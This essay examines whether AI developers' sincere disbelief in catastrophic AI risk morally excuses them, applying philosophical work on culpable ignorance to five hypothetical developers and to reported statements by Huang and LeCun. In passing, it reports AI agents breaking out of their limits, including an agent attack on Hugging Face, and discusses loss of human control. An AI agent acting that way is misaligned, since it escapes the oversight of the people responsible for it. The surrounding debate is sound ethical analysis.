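# Whether sincere disbelief in catastrophic AI risk excuses developers

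## What it means for disbelief to excuse

Some people who build advanced AI, or supply its builders, believe there is no real chance that it will kill or disempower humanity. Others in the industry consider the danger serious. If a catastrophe happened, the first group could say in their defence that they sincerely expected none. Moral philosophers have long argued about when this kind of defence succeeds, because people do harm by mistake as well as out of malice. Courts face a similar problem whenever a defendant says he never saw the danger.

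In this report, a developer is a person who builds advanced AI or leads that work, and who has some say over its design or release. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Disbelief is the judgement that this chance is nil or too small to matter, so someone who has never considered the risk does not disbelieve in it.

### What Huang and LeCun denied

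Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run the AI models of OpenAI and others. In September 2026, he said of 2030 that there was "0% chance that's going to be the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out.

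Whiteside, in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, reports that Huang also called it "completely false" that humanity would be gone in a decade. That remark covers a longer period, but it rejects a forecast, and a person can reject a forecast of extinction while granting some chance of it. King (2026), in *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*, wrote that Huang had said AI poses no extinction risk, but the sentences King quotes only cover the period up to 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also granted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. None of these remarks addresses mass death short of extinction, or a loss of human control in, say, the 2040s.

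Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their limits, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also reports the two answers separately.

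Not being worried is an attitude, and it leaves open what odds LeCun would give. He was more definite in Seoul on 12 October, where, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule over humanity. Together, his two statements come close to full disbelief, but Huang's reported words do not go that far.

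Disbelief can excuse people only for the harm they disbelieved in. If a loss of control killed millions of people in 2036, an estimate of zero risk for 2030 would not excuse anyone, because that estimate was not about 2036.

Many people who build these systems say the risk is real, so they could not plead disbelief after a disaster. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote on 12 September that AI's growing ability to build its own successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him that the industry should "pace the frontier", Financial Express reported. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent.

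The question here is whether a developer's sincere disbelief is an excuse if the danger is real. Whether Huang and LeCun have good reasons for their views, and whether they mean what they say, are separate questions.

### Excuse, justification and the two conditions of blame

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) helps show how an excuse differs from a justification. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John did this to get her out of the path of a bullet, he has a justification, and pressing the button was the right thing to do. If there was no bullet and he mistook the button for a light switch, pressing it was still wrong, since it hurt Mary for no good reason, but his mistake may excuse him by removing or reducing the blame.

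After a catastrophe, a developer might try to justify releasing the system by saying that the benefits were worth the risk, or might offer an excuse by saying "I thought there was no danger." The developer needs an excuse only if releasing the system was wrong.

Philosophers usually name two conditions for fairly blaming someone. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, and the epistemic condition requires that they were aware of what they were doing. Disbelief bears on the epistemic condition but not on control, since a developer who could have delayed a release could have done so whatever she believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia divides the epistemic condition into awareness of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. A disbelieving developer knows that she is building a powerful system and that she could build it more slowly or not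 at all. She is unaware of the consequences, and therefore of what makes the act wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must have foreseen a harm to be blamed for it. Some hold that she must have foreseen the very kind of event that happened, while others think it enough that she foresaw someone might get hurt. This matters a great deal for AI, because a developer may expect a system to lead to fraud, hacking and lost jobs and still put the chance of mass death at zero. If the system then caused mass death, she would have been aware of enough to bear at least some of the blame on the looser view, but not on the stricter one.

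The awareness need not amount to knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and poisons his wife with it. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that the powder was arsenic. But he correctly believed it was, and nobody would excuse him. Likewise, a developer who feared a catastrophe because of a bad argument, and went ahead anyway, could not use her lack of knowledge as an excuse.

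### Kinds of ignorance

Many recent writers on responsibility define ignorance as the lack of a true belief. On that definition, disbelief in catastrophic AI risk is ignorance only if the risk is real. A catastrophe would show that the chance had been above zero, but not that it had been large, because unlikely things also happen. Survivors therefore couldn't conclude from the disaster alone that the people who discounted the risk had been foolish.

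Ignorance can concern facts or morals, and disbelief in AI catastrophe concerns facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* illustrates factual ignorance with a pilot who begins take-off without realising that the gust lock, which holds the aircraft's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She knows that it would be wrong to take off with the lock engaged. To illustrate moral ignorance, it uses the policemen of Battalion 101, who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942, and supposes that they knew the facts but did not know they were doing wrong. Whether moral ignorance can excuse in the way that factual ignorance can is among the most disputed questions in the field.

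To excuse an act, ignorance must also have made a difference to it. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2007) distinguishes between acting *from* ignorance and acting merely *in* ignorance. A person acts from ignorance when she lacks a true belief and would have acted otherwise if she had held it. If she would have done the same thing had she known the truth, she acted in ignorance, but the ignorance does not explain the act. This test is hard for a developer to apply honestly. If she would still have gone ahead with a release after putting the danger at one in ten, her disbelief does not explain the release and so does not excuse it.

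Most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance for which the person is to blame, does not fully excuse, though a few dissent. Guerrero contrasts two characters whose ignorance came about differently. A president deciding whether to sign or veto a law consults economists, lawyers, scientists and moral advisers, deliberates for as long as time allows, and signs. The law does more harm than good, for reasons that none of the experts could have anticipated. A dogsitter has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines that feel no pain, so he keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to save himself a slightly longer walk. The dog yelps every time, and he could learn that he is wrong from magazines on his coffee table or from a friend who once took a class in animal psychology. He has thought about checking but has not bothered. Both characters are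 sincere and wrong, but the dogsitter is much easier to blame.

In Guerrero's template, a person is culpably ignorant if she did something that kept her from learning the truth, or failed to do something such as investigate, when she ought to have behaved differently, and that failure produced her ignorance. Holly Smith, who wrote the classic paper on the subject, calls the earlier act or omission a *benighting act*. Blame for the later harm then derives from blame for the benighting act. John's benighting act might be throwing away the unread booklet that explained the button. The disputed part is the "ought", because people disagree about how much a person ought to investigate before she acts.

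Lawyers and philosophers also use two terms for fault short of intention. Recklessness is consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk.

Guerrero lists three ways of being ignorant of a fact: a person may never have thought about it, may have thought about it and reached a false belief, or may have thought about it and remained unsure what to believe. He observes that only the unsure person is taking a chance when she acts, because only she is aware of her ignorance. Disbelief proper is the second kind, a false belief reached after at least a little thought.

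### Five developers

Human extinction would leave nobody to blame or do the blaming, but catastrophic AI risk also includes disasters that kill a great many people and leave the rest alive, and a loss of control might leave most people alive. Survivors would want to know who was at fault. Whether disbelief excuses a developer also matters before anything goes wrong, because it affects what she has reason to do if she wants to stay blameless. If sincere disbelief excuses her however she came by it, she has no reason to examine it. If it excuses her only after a serious search for the truth, she has reason to search, though even an honest search may not be enough if a small remaining doubt defeats the excuse.

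Imagine five developers who differ only in their state of mind. Each is in charge of a similar system and could have delayed its release or put tighter controls on it, but did neither. Each system later contributes to a catastrophe that kills many people and leaves survivors.

- Developer A never considered the risk. She worked on making the system useful, and the thought that it might kill people on a large scale did not cross her mind.
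- Developer B studied the best arguments for the danger, took them to critics who would press him, and rejected them. He was wrong.
- Developer C began to doubt that the system was safe. A funding round was under way, so she dropped the matter, and she never picked it up again. By the time of the release she feels certain that there is no danger.
- Developer D thinks a catastrophe unlikely. Asked for his credence, meaning how likely he takes it to be, he says 1 per cent.
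- Developer E accepts everything that the worried people say about the facts. She thinks the gamble morally acceptable, or thinks that it would be no bad thing if AI replaced humanity.

A is in the first of Guerrero's states, so she is simply ignorant and not a disbeliever. Her ignorance is hard to explain, because she would have had to miss, for instance, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in which AI experts and public figures called for reducing that risk to be a global priority. Her state is easier to imagine in the field's earlier years. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has said something similar, though less extreme, about himself. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and that he focused too much on the good side of his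 work.

B resembles the president and has the strongest claim to be excused, so if disbelief does not excuse him, it probably excuses no one.

C started out unsure, dropped the matter, and ended up with the same mistaken belief as B, held just as sincerely. Dropping the matter looks like a benighting act, but the template requires that the failure to investigate *produced* the ignorance, and B investigated and still went wrong. C could say that a proper inquiry would have left her with the same belief. She may be right, in which case anyone who still wants to blame her has to find the fault in the neglect itself or in the reason for it.

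D is harder to classify. Guerrero mostly sets degrees of belief aside to keep his account simple. If belief is treated as yes-or-no, D believes that no catastrophe will happen, which puts him in the same category as B. But D is not ignorant of the risk, since he estimates it at 1 per cent. Whether he counts as a disbeliever depends on whether a 1 per cent chance of mass death is too small to matter, and saying that it is too small is already a moral judgement.

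E cannot plead factual ignorance. People like her are rarer than the others, at least in public. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who thinks that people could lose control of advanced AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If E's moral view is correct, she has a justification and needs no excuse. If it is false, she can plead only that she did not know her conduct was wrong, as the policemen of Battalion 101 would have had to.

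## The view that sincere disbelief excuses

Most people would excuse developer B, who studied the danger and got it wrong, but would hesitate to excuse C, who dropped her doubts during a funding round. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have defended an argument that probably implies both are excused. Zimmerman published the first version in 1997, and Rosen and Levy later developed their own. The argument starts from the ordinary thought that an innocent mistake is an excuse and ends with the conclusion that people are usually wrong to blame those who do harm in ignorance.

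### The regress argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument using John, who started the treadmill because he took the button for a light switch.

1. John did not know what the button did, so he deserves blame for Mary's broken arm only if he deserves blame for not knowing.
2. He could not simply choose to have the right belief about the button. He therefore deserves blame for not knowing only if he deserves blame for a benighting act, such as throwing away the booklet that explained it.
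3. Throwing away a booklet is an act like any other. If John did not realise that this was wrong either, he deserves blame for it only if he deserves blame for that further piece of ignorance.
4. The same goes for whatever caused the further ignorance, and so on into the past. The chain can only end in something John did while knowing that it was wrong.

So a person who deserves blame either knew she was doing wrong or is ignorant because of something she earlier did knowing it was wrong. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*. Rosen wrote in 2004 that "[o]ur first sin must be a knowing sin" (quoted in Talbert 2013, *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*).

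Zimmerman and Rosen set a high bar for this knowledge. When a person acts, she must be consciously thinking that the act is wrong, all things considered. Someone who thinks "this is a bit unfair, but it's for the best" does not meet the bar. Zimmerman argues that nobody can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, unless she has it in mind, so a belief that is out of mind plays no part in her reasons for acting and can't make her culpable.

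In *Culpable ignorance*, Levy reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks we can reasonably expect someone to take an opportunity to learn more only if she judges that she ought to. He therefore also disagrees with philosophers who think people can be at fault for neglecting a duty of inquiry they do not recognise.

The argument relies heavily on the claim that people can't choose their beliefs. A developer can decide to postpone a release, but she can't simply decide to believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Even a large bribe wouldn't make her believe it, though she might say she did. She can choose to read a paper or invite a critic to lunch, and these choices may change her mind, but she can't choose whether they do. If she deserves blame for her belief, it has to be because of choices like these.

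Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker called Ed who strays onto private land after watching carefully for signs but missing them. Ed could have looked up the property lines in the municipal office before setting out, but walkers aren't required to do that. In a second version, someone has slipped a map of the property lines into his backpack without his knowledge. The truth is now very easy to find, but Ed has no reason to look for it and is still not at fault. Whether he is at fault depends on what he had a duty to find out, which can be much less than what he could have found out.

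Some people have a greater duty to inquire. Rosen says that an expert entrusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to know. This seems to fit people who build advanced AI, though it is debatable who entrusted them with the decision. A developer can therefore do wrong even if her inquiry would have been ample for a walker. But on the regress argument, she deserves blame for that wrong only if she knew her inquiry was inadequate, or if her ignorance of this resulted from an earlier wrong she knowingly committed.

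### Mistakes about morality

Rosen thinks all this applies to moral mistakes as much as to factual ones, a claim he calls the Parity Thesis. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he also tentatively extends it to mistakes about what one has most reason to do. In one of his examples, a man called Bill knows it is wrong to lie to his wife but blamelessly believes that his own interests sometimes matter more. Rosen thinks Bill's wife would have no good grounds for blaming him.

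Rosen's 1999 examples are easier to accept. In one, a Sumerian lord buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery in principle, and it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong. In another, Harry Truman orders the bombing of Hiroshima after reviewing the moral arguments as carefully as such a decision demands. Rosen supposes that Truman got the answer wrong, and says he would still be blameless because he had done everything anyone could reasonably expect of him. Rosen's Truman is much like developer B, except that his mistake is about right and wrong.

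If Rosen is right, even developers who accept that the danger is real may have an excuse. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Bjornsson describes Vera, who knows there may be a vase outside a museum door and thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it. She seems blameworthy. But if all blame must trace back to knowing wrongdoing, she is blameworthy only if she earlier risked reaching the wrong moral conclusion while believing that risk was unjustifiable. Developer D, if he thinks a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is acceptable, is in Vera's position, and so is E.

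A reader who finds this implausible can reject the Parity Thesis and still excuse B, because B's mistake is purely factual. But C's defence may depend on the thesis, because of what she did and did not know when she dropped the matter.

### Developers A, B and C

On this view, developer A, who never considered the danger, is to blame only if she once knowingly passed up a chance to learn about it. For example, a colleague might have offered to explain why he was worried, and she might have gone home despite thinking that she ought to hear him out. But someone who has never thought about a risk has usually never thought that she should look into it either, so in most versions of A's story there is no such moment, and her lack of curiosity excuses her.

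B is the easy case. He inquired thoroughly, so there was no benighting act to blame him for. Even someone who rejected every step of the regress argument could excuse him.

Whether C is to blame depends on what she was thinking when she dropped the matter. She knowingly did wrong if she thought, "I ought to settle this before we release anything, and I'm not going to, because the investors are waiting," and realised that she might end up wrong about the danger as a result. On the regress argument, she could then deserve blame for the catastrophe, even though she felt certain by the time of the release that there was no danger.

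Suppose instead that she thought, "The company has to survive first, other people are working on this, and I'll come back to it." She knew that she was leaving open the question of whether people would die, but she did not think that doing so was wrong. This is moral ignorance, so her defence needs the Parity Thesis. If moral ignorance does not excuse, then knowing what she was neglecting, and why, may be enough to make her blameworthy. If it does excuse, she is blameless unless her belief that her conduct was acceptable resulted from something she had earlier done knowing it was wrong.

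In another version, C begins by thinking that she must look into the danger but talks herself out of it over a week. Rosen calls this ordinary weakness of will and distinguishes it from akrasia, because the weak person's judgement has changed by the time she acts. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, gives a real example. Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, claimed in court that altering data had come to seem right because the people in his lab depended on him for their salaries and he needed grants to pay them. A developer in the middle of a funding round could make a similar claim.

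These three versions of C look almost identical from the outside. After the disaster, investigators might find the email in which she raised her doubt and the date on which she stopped mentioning it. They would be much less likely to find out whether she thought she was doing wrong. Rosen argues that minds, including one's own, are so opaque that nobody can ever be confident that a particular person acted akratically. He concludes that nobody can be confident that a particular person deserves blame, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody deserves it.

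FitzPatrick thinks Rosen exaggerates. He says he often knows perfectly well, while eating another bowl of Belgian chocolate ice cream, that he shouldn't be eating it, given his cholesterol. People often feel guilt or shame in the middle of an act, which is good evidence that they judge it to be wrong, though not proof, since upbringing can make people ashamed of things they consider harmless. He thinks we can have similar evidence about other people. Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, likewise grants that blame requires akrasia but holds that attributions of blame are sometimes justified.

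FitzPatrick's point about the ice cream is convincing. C herself may remember clearly whether she felt guilty. If she wrote to a friend that she felt awful about dropping the question, outsiders would have some evidence too. But few people write such things down, and as FitzPatrick says, pleading confusion is often less embarrassing than admitting that one knew better. So outsiders could sometimes show that a developer like C knowingly did wrong, but I expect this to be rare.

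### Does the argument excuse too many people?

If the regress argument is sound, it applies to everyone. Guerrero's dogsitter is excused unless he thought he ought to check whether dogs feel pain. The policemen of Battalion 101 are excused if they saw nothing wrong in the shootings and had never knowingly neglected the question. Zimmerman and Levy think people very rarely commit benighting acts knowingly, because a person seldom sees a precaution against ignorance, judges that she must take it, and then declines. Most philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake.

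Several critics add that the view would let people avoid blame by not thinking about whether their conduct is right. Defenders can partly answer this objection, because an executive who bans discussion of catastrophic risk so that nobody can blame her later presumably knows that the ban is wrong, and so would not escape blame. But if a company's culture is one where nobody raises the subject, its staff may never have the thought that would make them blameworthy.

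The defenders of the argument mostly accept its consequences. Zimmerman devoted a book to it, *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022), and calls his own view "pretty radical", according to a review by Robichaud (2025). The publisher's summary of the book describes the result as "a disturbing verdict" and says that the argument, after revision, survives the challenges to it. Zimmerman and Rosen do not think that the excused people acted rightly, but they regard blame as serious and think it is unfair to blame a person for doing what she blamelessly believed she should.

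The weight of the objection depends on whether one trusts the steps of the argument more than one's reactions to particular wrongdoers. Either way, a developer who says she is blameless because she never knowingly did wrong has to say the same of everyone else who never knowingly did wrong, including many people she probably wants to keep blaming.

### Awareness in the background

A more modest response still traces blame back to an earlier act, but doesn't require that the person was consciously thinking the act was wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji imagines Tara drinking her third gin and tonic. She isn't thinking that she shouldn't get drunk, but she would agree at once if anyone asked her, and Haji thinks she may deserve blame. Rik Peels makes the same point about a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the food that triggers it.

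Peels also answers Zimmerman's claim that a belief plays no part in a person's reasons for acting if she isn't thinking about it. Someone who decides to go to the park may be thinking only that she needs a break from work, but her beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends tend to be there help explain why she goes there and not somewhere else. A background belief that an act is wrong can also play a part, since a person can act in spite of it.

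Levy originally sided with Zimmerman. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that people can only be expected to do what they can arrive at by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can deliberately reason from considerations she is unaware of. In work from 2013 and 2014, he accepted that background awareness can be enough. He also came to hold that a person must be aware of the facts that give her act its moral character, but need not be aware that it is wrong. Even Zimmerman seems to make an exception for people who do wrong deliberately but out of habit.

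The example closest to C's case is another of Haji's. Susan's libertarian friends tell her that she has no obligation to pay taxes. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she badly wants to fit in, so she consciously judges that she shouldn't pay while still unconsciously believing that she should. Haji thinks that she deserves blame if she doesn't pay. Likewise, if C unconsciously believed that she shouldn't drop the matter, she would deserve blame for dropping it, whatever she told herself about the company's survival. B had no such belief, so he is still excused, and A probably is too.

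Philip Robichaud goes further in *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia*, arguing against Levy that a person can be rationally capable of inquiring without judging that she must. Few drivers think they are obliged to check their brake lights before every journey, but a driver may well think it would be good to. If the lights then fail and someone dies, Robichaud thinks the driver can deserve blame, because she had enough reason to check. Levy replies that when a person's reasons do not settle what to do, trivial features of her surroundings will decide it, so it is not reasonable to expect her to choose the better option. If Robichaud is right, merely thinking it would be good to get the system checked would be enough to make C blameworthy. Guerrero goes further still and thinks that being unsure whether an act is wrong can be enough.

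These changes would make many more developers blameworthy, but it would not be much easier to tell which ones, because a belief someone is not thinking about is at least as hard to detect as a conscious one.

### Partial excuse

Suppose that C did know she was doing wrong when she dropped the matter. She deserves blame for that, but it is a further question whether she deserves blame for the deaths. Smith (1983) distinguishes three answers. Conservatives think that culpable ignorance is no excuse at all, so C deserves full blame for the deaths. Liberals think that it is a full excuse, so she deserves blame only for dropping the matter. Moderates think that it is a partial excuse. (The labels have nothing to do with politics.)

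*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) defends the middle position with the case of Anne, a lifeguard who pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if Anne had used the procedure designed for infants. She did not know this procedure because she had slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. Goodrich thinks that Anne is culpable to some degree for failing to save the infant.

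Anne's case is difficult for moderates because she was trying to save a life at the pool, and nothing was wrong with that motive. She had her bad motive earlier, on the day of the training. Smith objects that past faulty motives do not show that a person has faulty motives now, so it is hard to see how blame for the cigarette could become blame for the death.

Goodrich replies that blame for the later act need not derive from the cigarette. He holds that a person is culpable for a wrong act unless something cancels the blame, as a good motive can. His example is Erwin, who rings a friend's doorbell without knowing that someone has wired it to a bomb thousands of miles away. Nothing counts against Erwin's excuse, so there is no reason to blame him. Anne's wish to save the infant would excuse her in the same way, but her earlier recklessness caused the mistaken belief she acted on, which weakens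 her excuse without removing it.

C's position at the release is like Anne's at the pool. She wants to release a useful product and believes it is safe, but she believes this because she abandoned the question when it was inconvenient. On Goodrich's account, she would deserve more blame for the deaths than B, whose excuse still holds, but less than a developer who released the same system believing it might well kill people.

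Goodrich adapts a condition from Robichaud and Jan Willem Wieland, on which an earlier lapse weakens an excuse only if it shows too little concern for the same thing that makes the later act wrong. C neglected a question about people's lives, and the release was wrong because it endangered lives, so her lapse counts. If she had instead missed a crucial safety briefing because she was busy falsifying her expenses, that lapse would not count.

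Goodrich considers only ignorance of non-moral facts, so his account does not cover E. He claims to have shown that moderates can explain their view, not that he has refuted the liberals. The choice between the two views matters a lot when the harm is very large. If the liberals are right, C deserves blame only for dropping an inquiry, whether her system kills no one or a million people.

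## The view that disbelief excuses only if it was reached with due care

A reader who blames C for dropping her doubts probably doesn't first ask whether she knew that dropping them was wrong. It seems enough that she should have looked into the danger and didn't. Many philosophers agree that sincere disbelief excuses only people who took due care in reaching it. They disagree about what due care involves, and about whether people can be at fault for carelessness they didn't notice.

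### Clifford's shipowner

The British mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford made the case for this view in 1877 with a story that Satta reprints and discusses in *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*. A shipowner is about to send out a ship full of emigrants. The ship is old, not very well built, and has often needed repairs. He doubts whether it is seaworthy and thinks that perhaps he should have it overhauled, at great expense. But he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, decides to trust in Providence, and puts aside his suspicions about builders and contractors. He is sincerely convinced that the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

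Clifford considers the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He argues that the owner's sincerity is no defence, because the evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. The owner came to his belief by stifling his doubts, when he should have investigated them. C is in much the same position, since both had a doubt that would have been expensive to settle and got rid of it without finding out whether it was justified.

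Clifford says that the shipowner "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his conviction. Zimmerman and Rosen could therefore blame him too, if he realised at the time that this was wrong, so he is not a clear counterexample to the regress argument. Clifford's second story is a better test. Some agitators on an island accuse a religious minority of taking children away from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. The agitators had believed their charges sincerely and conscientiously, and nothing in the story suggests that they ever had doubts. Clifford still condemns them, because they had listened to prejudice and passion. If he is right, a developer who has never felt uneasy can be as much at fault as C.

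Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many more safely. He thinks the owner would be no less guilty and "would only have been not found out". In Satta's modern version, you land safely in Los Angeles and then learn that nobody properly inspected your plane. The inspector didn't want the inconvenience, so she convinced herself that an inspection wasn't necessary. Satta asks whether you would be angry with her, and most people probably would be.

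This goes further than the idea of culpable ignorance. If the ship was sound, the owner's belief was true and he was not ignorant, so his fault must lie in how he came to believe it. Likewise, a developer who releases a system without proper inquiry is to blame from that day, whether or not a catastrophe follows. It is harder to accept that the owner is *equally* guilty whether or not the ship sinks. Perhaps he is equally careless either way, but is also to blame for the passengers' deaths if it sinks.

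The shipowner example also helps with the problem that people can't choose their beliefs. Clifford points out that even a man who can't help feeling certain about his ship can have it examined before it sails, so his certainty doesn't release him from the duty to investigate. Similarly, a developer who can't make herself doubt that her system is safe can still pay someone to test it.

Clifford concluded that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The case against a careless developer doesn't require such a broad principle. In both of Clifford's stories, the belief mattered greatly to other people. One can think that such beliefs call for care without thinking it immoral to be careless about who will win a football match.

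### FitzPatrick and Levy on Mr Potter

FitzPatrick's account is more precise than Clifford's. He asks whether the person could reasonably have been expected, given her abilities and opportunities, to do something that would have corrected or prevented her ignorance. If so, she is to blame when she knew she ought to do it and didn't, or when she failed to do it because of vices such as arrogance, dismissiveness, laziness or incuriosity, whether or not she recognised them as vices.

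FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, the rich businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who treats poor families ruthlessly and thinks his methods are "permissibly aggressive". Potter is well educated and has lived for years in the same town as George Bailey, who sees things very differently, so he has had plenty of opportunity to learn that he is wrong. FitzPatrick imagines him dismissing views like Bailey's as "socialist" without honestly considering them. Since Potter never believes that he is doing wrong, he is blameless according to the regress argument. FitzPatrick blames him because only complacency and arrogance kept him from knowing better.

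Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect better of Potter. *Expecting Better of the Ignorantly Unreasonable* (2010) quotes Levy as writing that "our reasoning procedures can only operate on our actual representations", meaning that people have to reason from what they already believe. Potter believes that his critics are talking nonsense, so listening to them would seem to him a waste of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy grants that Potter has the vices FitzPatrick describes. But Potter doesn't see them as vices, so they give him no reason to change.

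FitzPatrick's description of Potter contains a reply. As a businessman, Potter would never judge the stock market by listening only to one group of analysts who stood to gain from a particular answer. So he already believes that people go wrong when they hear only from interested parties, and he could infer from this that he should hear George Bailey out, but he doesn't apply the lesson to his own morals. FitzPatrick concedes that someone who had never learned the importance of testing his beliefs might have an excuse.

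Levy's second objection is that FitzPatrick holds different acts to different standards. On FitzPatrick's account, Potter is to blame for ruining a family only if he knew that it was wrong or is to blame for not knowing. Yet he can be to blame for dismissing an argument without knowing that dismissing it was wrong. FitzPatrick needs this difference to stop the regress, and it is fair to ask what justifies it.

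However, his reply to the first objection works better for developers than for Potter. Potter would have to apply a lesson from finance to ethics, while a developer only has to apply a lesson from one engineering problem to another. She wouldn't let the programmer who wrote a payment system be the only person to check it, however sure he was that it had no bugs. If she relies on her own unchecked confidence about whether a system could kill people, she is applying a lower standard than she applies to billing errors, and she already has the beliefs she needs to notice this.

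C can still argue that a proper inquiry would not have changed her mind. If she is right, she neglected a duty, but under FitzPatrick's test she is not culpable for her ignorance, and so not for the deaths either, because the test only covers steps that would have prevented or corrected the ignorance. Clifford would still blame her. Because she did not inquire properly, nobody knows what she would have concluded, so in practice she would find it hard to show that she is right.

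### Blame without awareness or vice

Some philosophers think a person can be to blame for ignorance that involves neither knowing neglect nor any vice. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. This has never taken long before, but this time she spends several hours sorting out a dispute over a punishment and forgets the dog. She returns to find it unconscious. She bore the dog no ill will, and there was nothing wrong with leaving it for a few minutes. Sher still thinks she is to blame, because she could and should have remembered the dog.

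Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, develops this idea with one of Rosen's examples. A surgeon orders the wrong type of blood for a patient because she forgot to double-check his chart. She may be conscientious, and she didn't forget on purpose. Rudy thinks she is culpably ignorant of the patient's blood type if she had the ability to remember to check the chart and a fair opportunity to use it. He assumes that normal adults have both unless there is evidence against it, such as a disease that damages memory or a third twelve-hour shift in a row. But he thinks she deserves less blame than a surgeon who knowingly did the same harm.

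The obvious objection is that people don't control what they remember or notice. Sher responds by giving up the idea that blame requires control. Rudy keeps that idea, but argues that a person has control if she has the relevant ability and a fair chance to use it, even if she doesn't. He admits he has no conclusive argument against people who think control has to be deliberate.

Philosophers also disagree about why people blame Alessandra at all. Levy and Talbert suspect that people see the bad outcome and wrongly infer that she didn't care. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues, which found that ordinary people's judgements about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person cared.

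On this view, developer A is to blame for never having considered the risk unless something hindered her, whether or not she was lazy or arrogant. Randolph Clarke reaches a similar conclusion for slightly different reasons. He thinks a person can be to blame for what she does in ignorance, even if she is not to blame for the ignorance itself, if that ignorance falls below the standard we can expect of someone with her abilities.

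B's excuse is less secure on the views of Sher, Clarke and Rudy than on FitzPatrick's test. He did his duty of inquiry, but they ask whether he should and could have been *aware* of the danger. If the evidence in front of him clearly pointed to a catastrophe and he misread it, he seems to have had the ability and a fair opportunity to see the danger, so he may be to blame despite all his work. He has a better excuse if the evidence was unclear.

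### How the duty of inquiry rises with the stakes

Guerrero compares two people who want to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he has done enough if he knocks, puts his head round the door and shouts a few times. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she may have to check every room, perhaps twice. Even if they start with the same evidence, Jill has to do more because of what she will do if she decides the house is empty.

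Suppose that Jill only knocks and shouts. Guerrero offers two possible descriptions of her mistake. Either she is justified in believing that the house is empty but must not act on that belief, or, with so much at stake, she is not even justified in believing it. He thinks there is little difference between the two, and claims only that she must investigate further before she acts.

The first description fits disbelief in catastrophic AI risk rather well. A retired professor and the head of an AI company might read the same papers and both conclude that there is no danger. Even if both were equally reasonable in believing this, the professor could stop investigating, while the head of the company would have more checking to do before a release.

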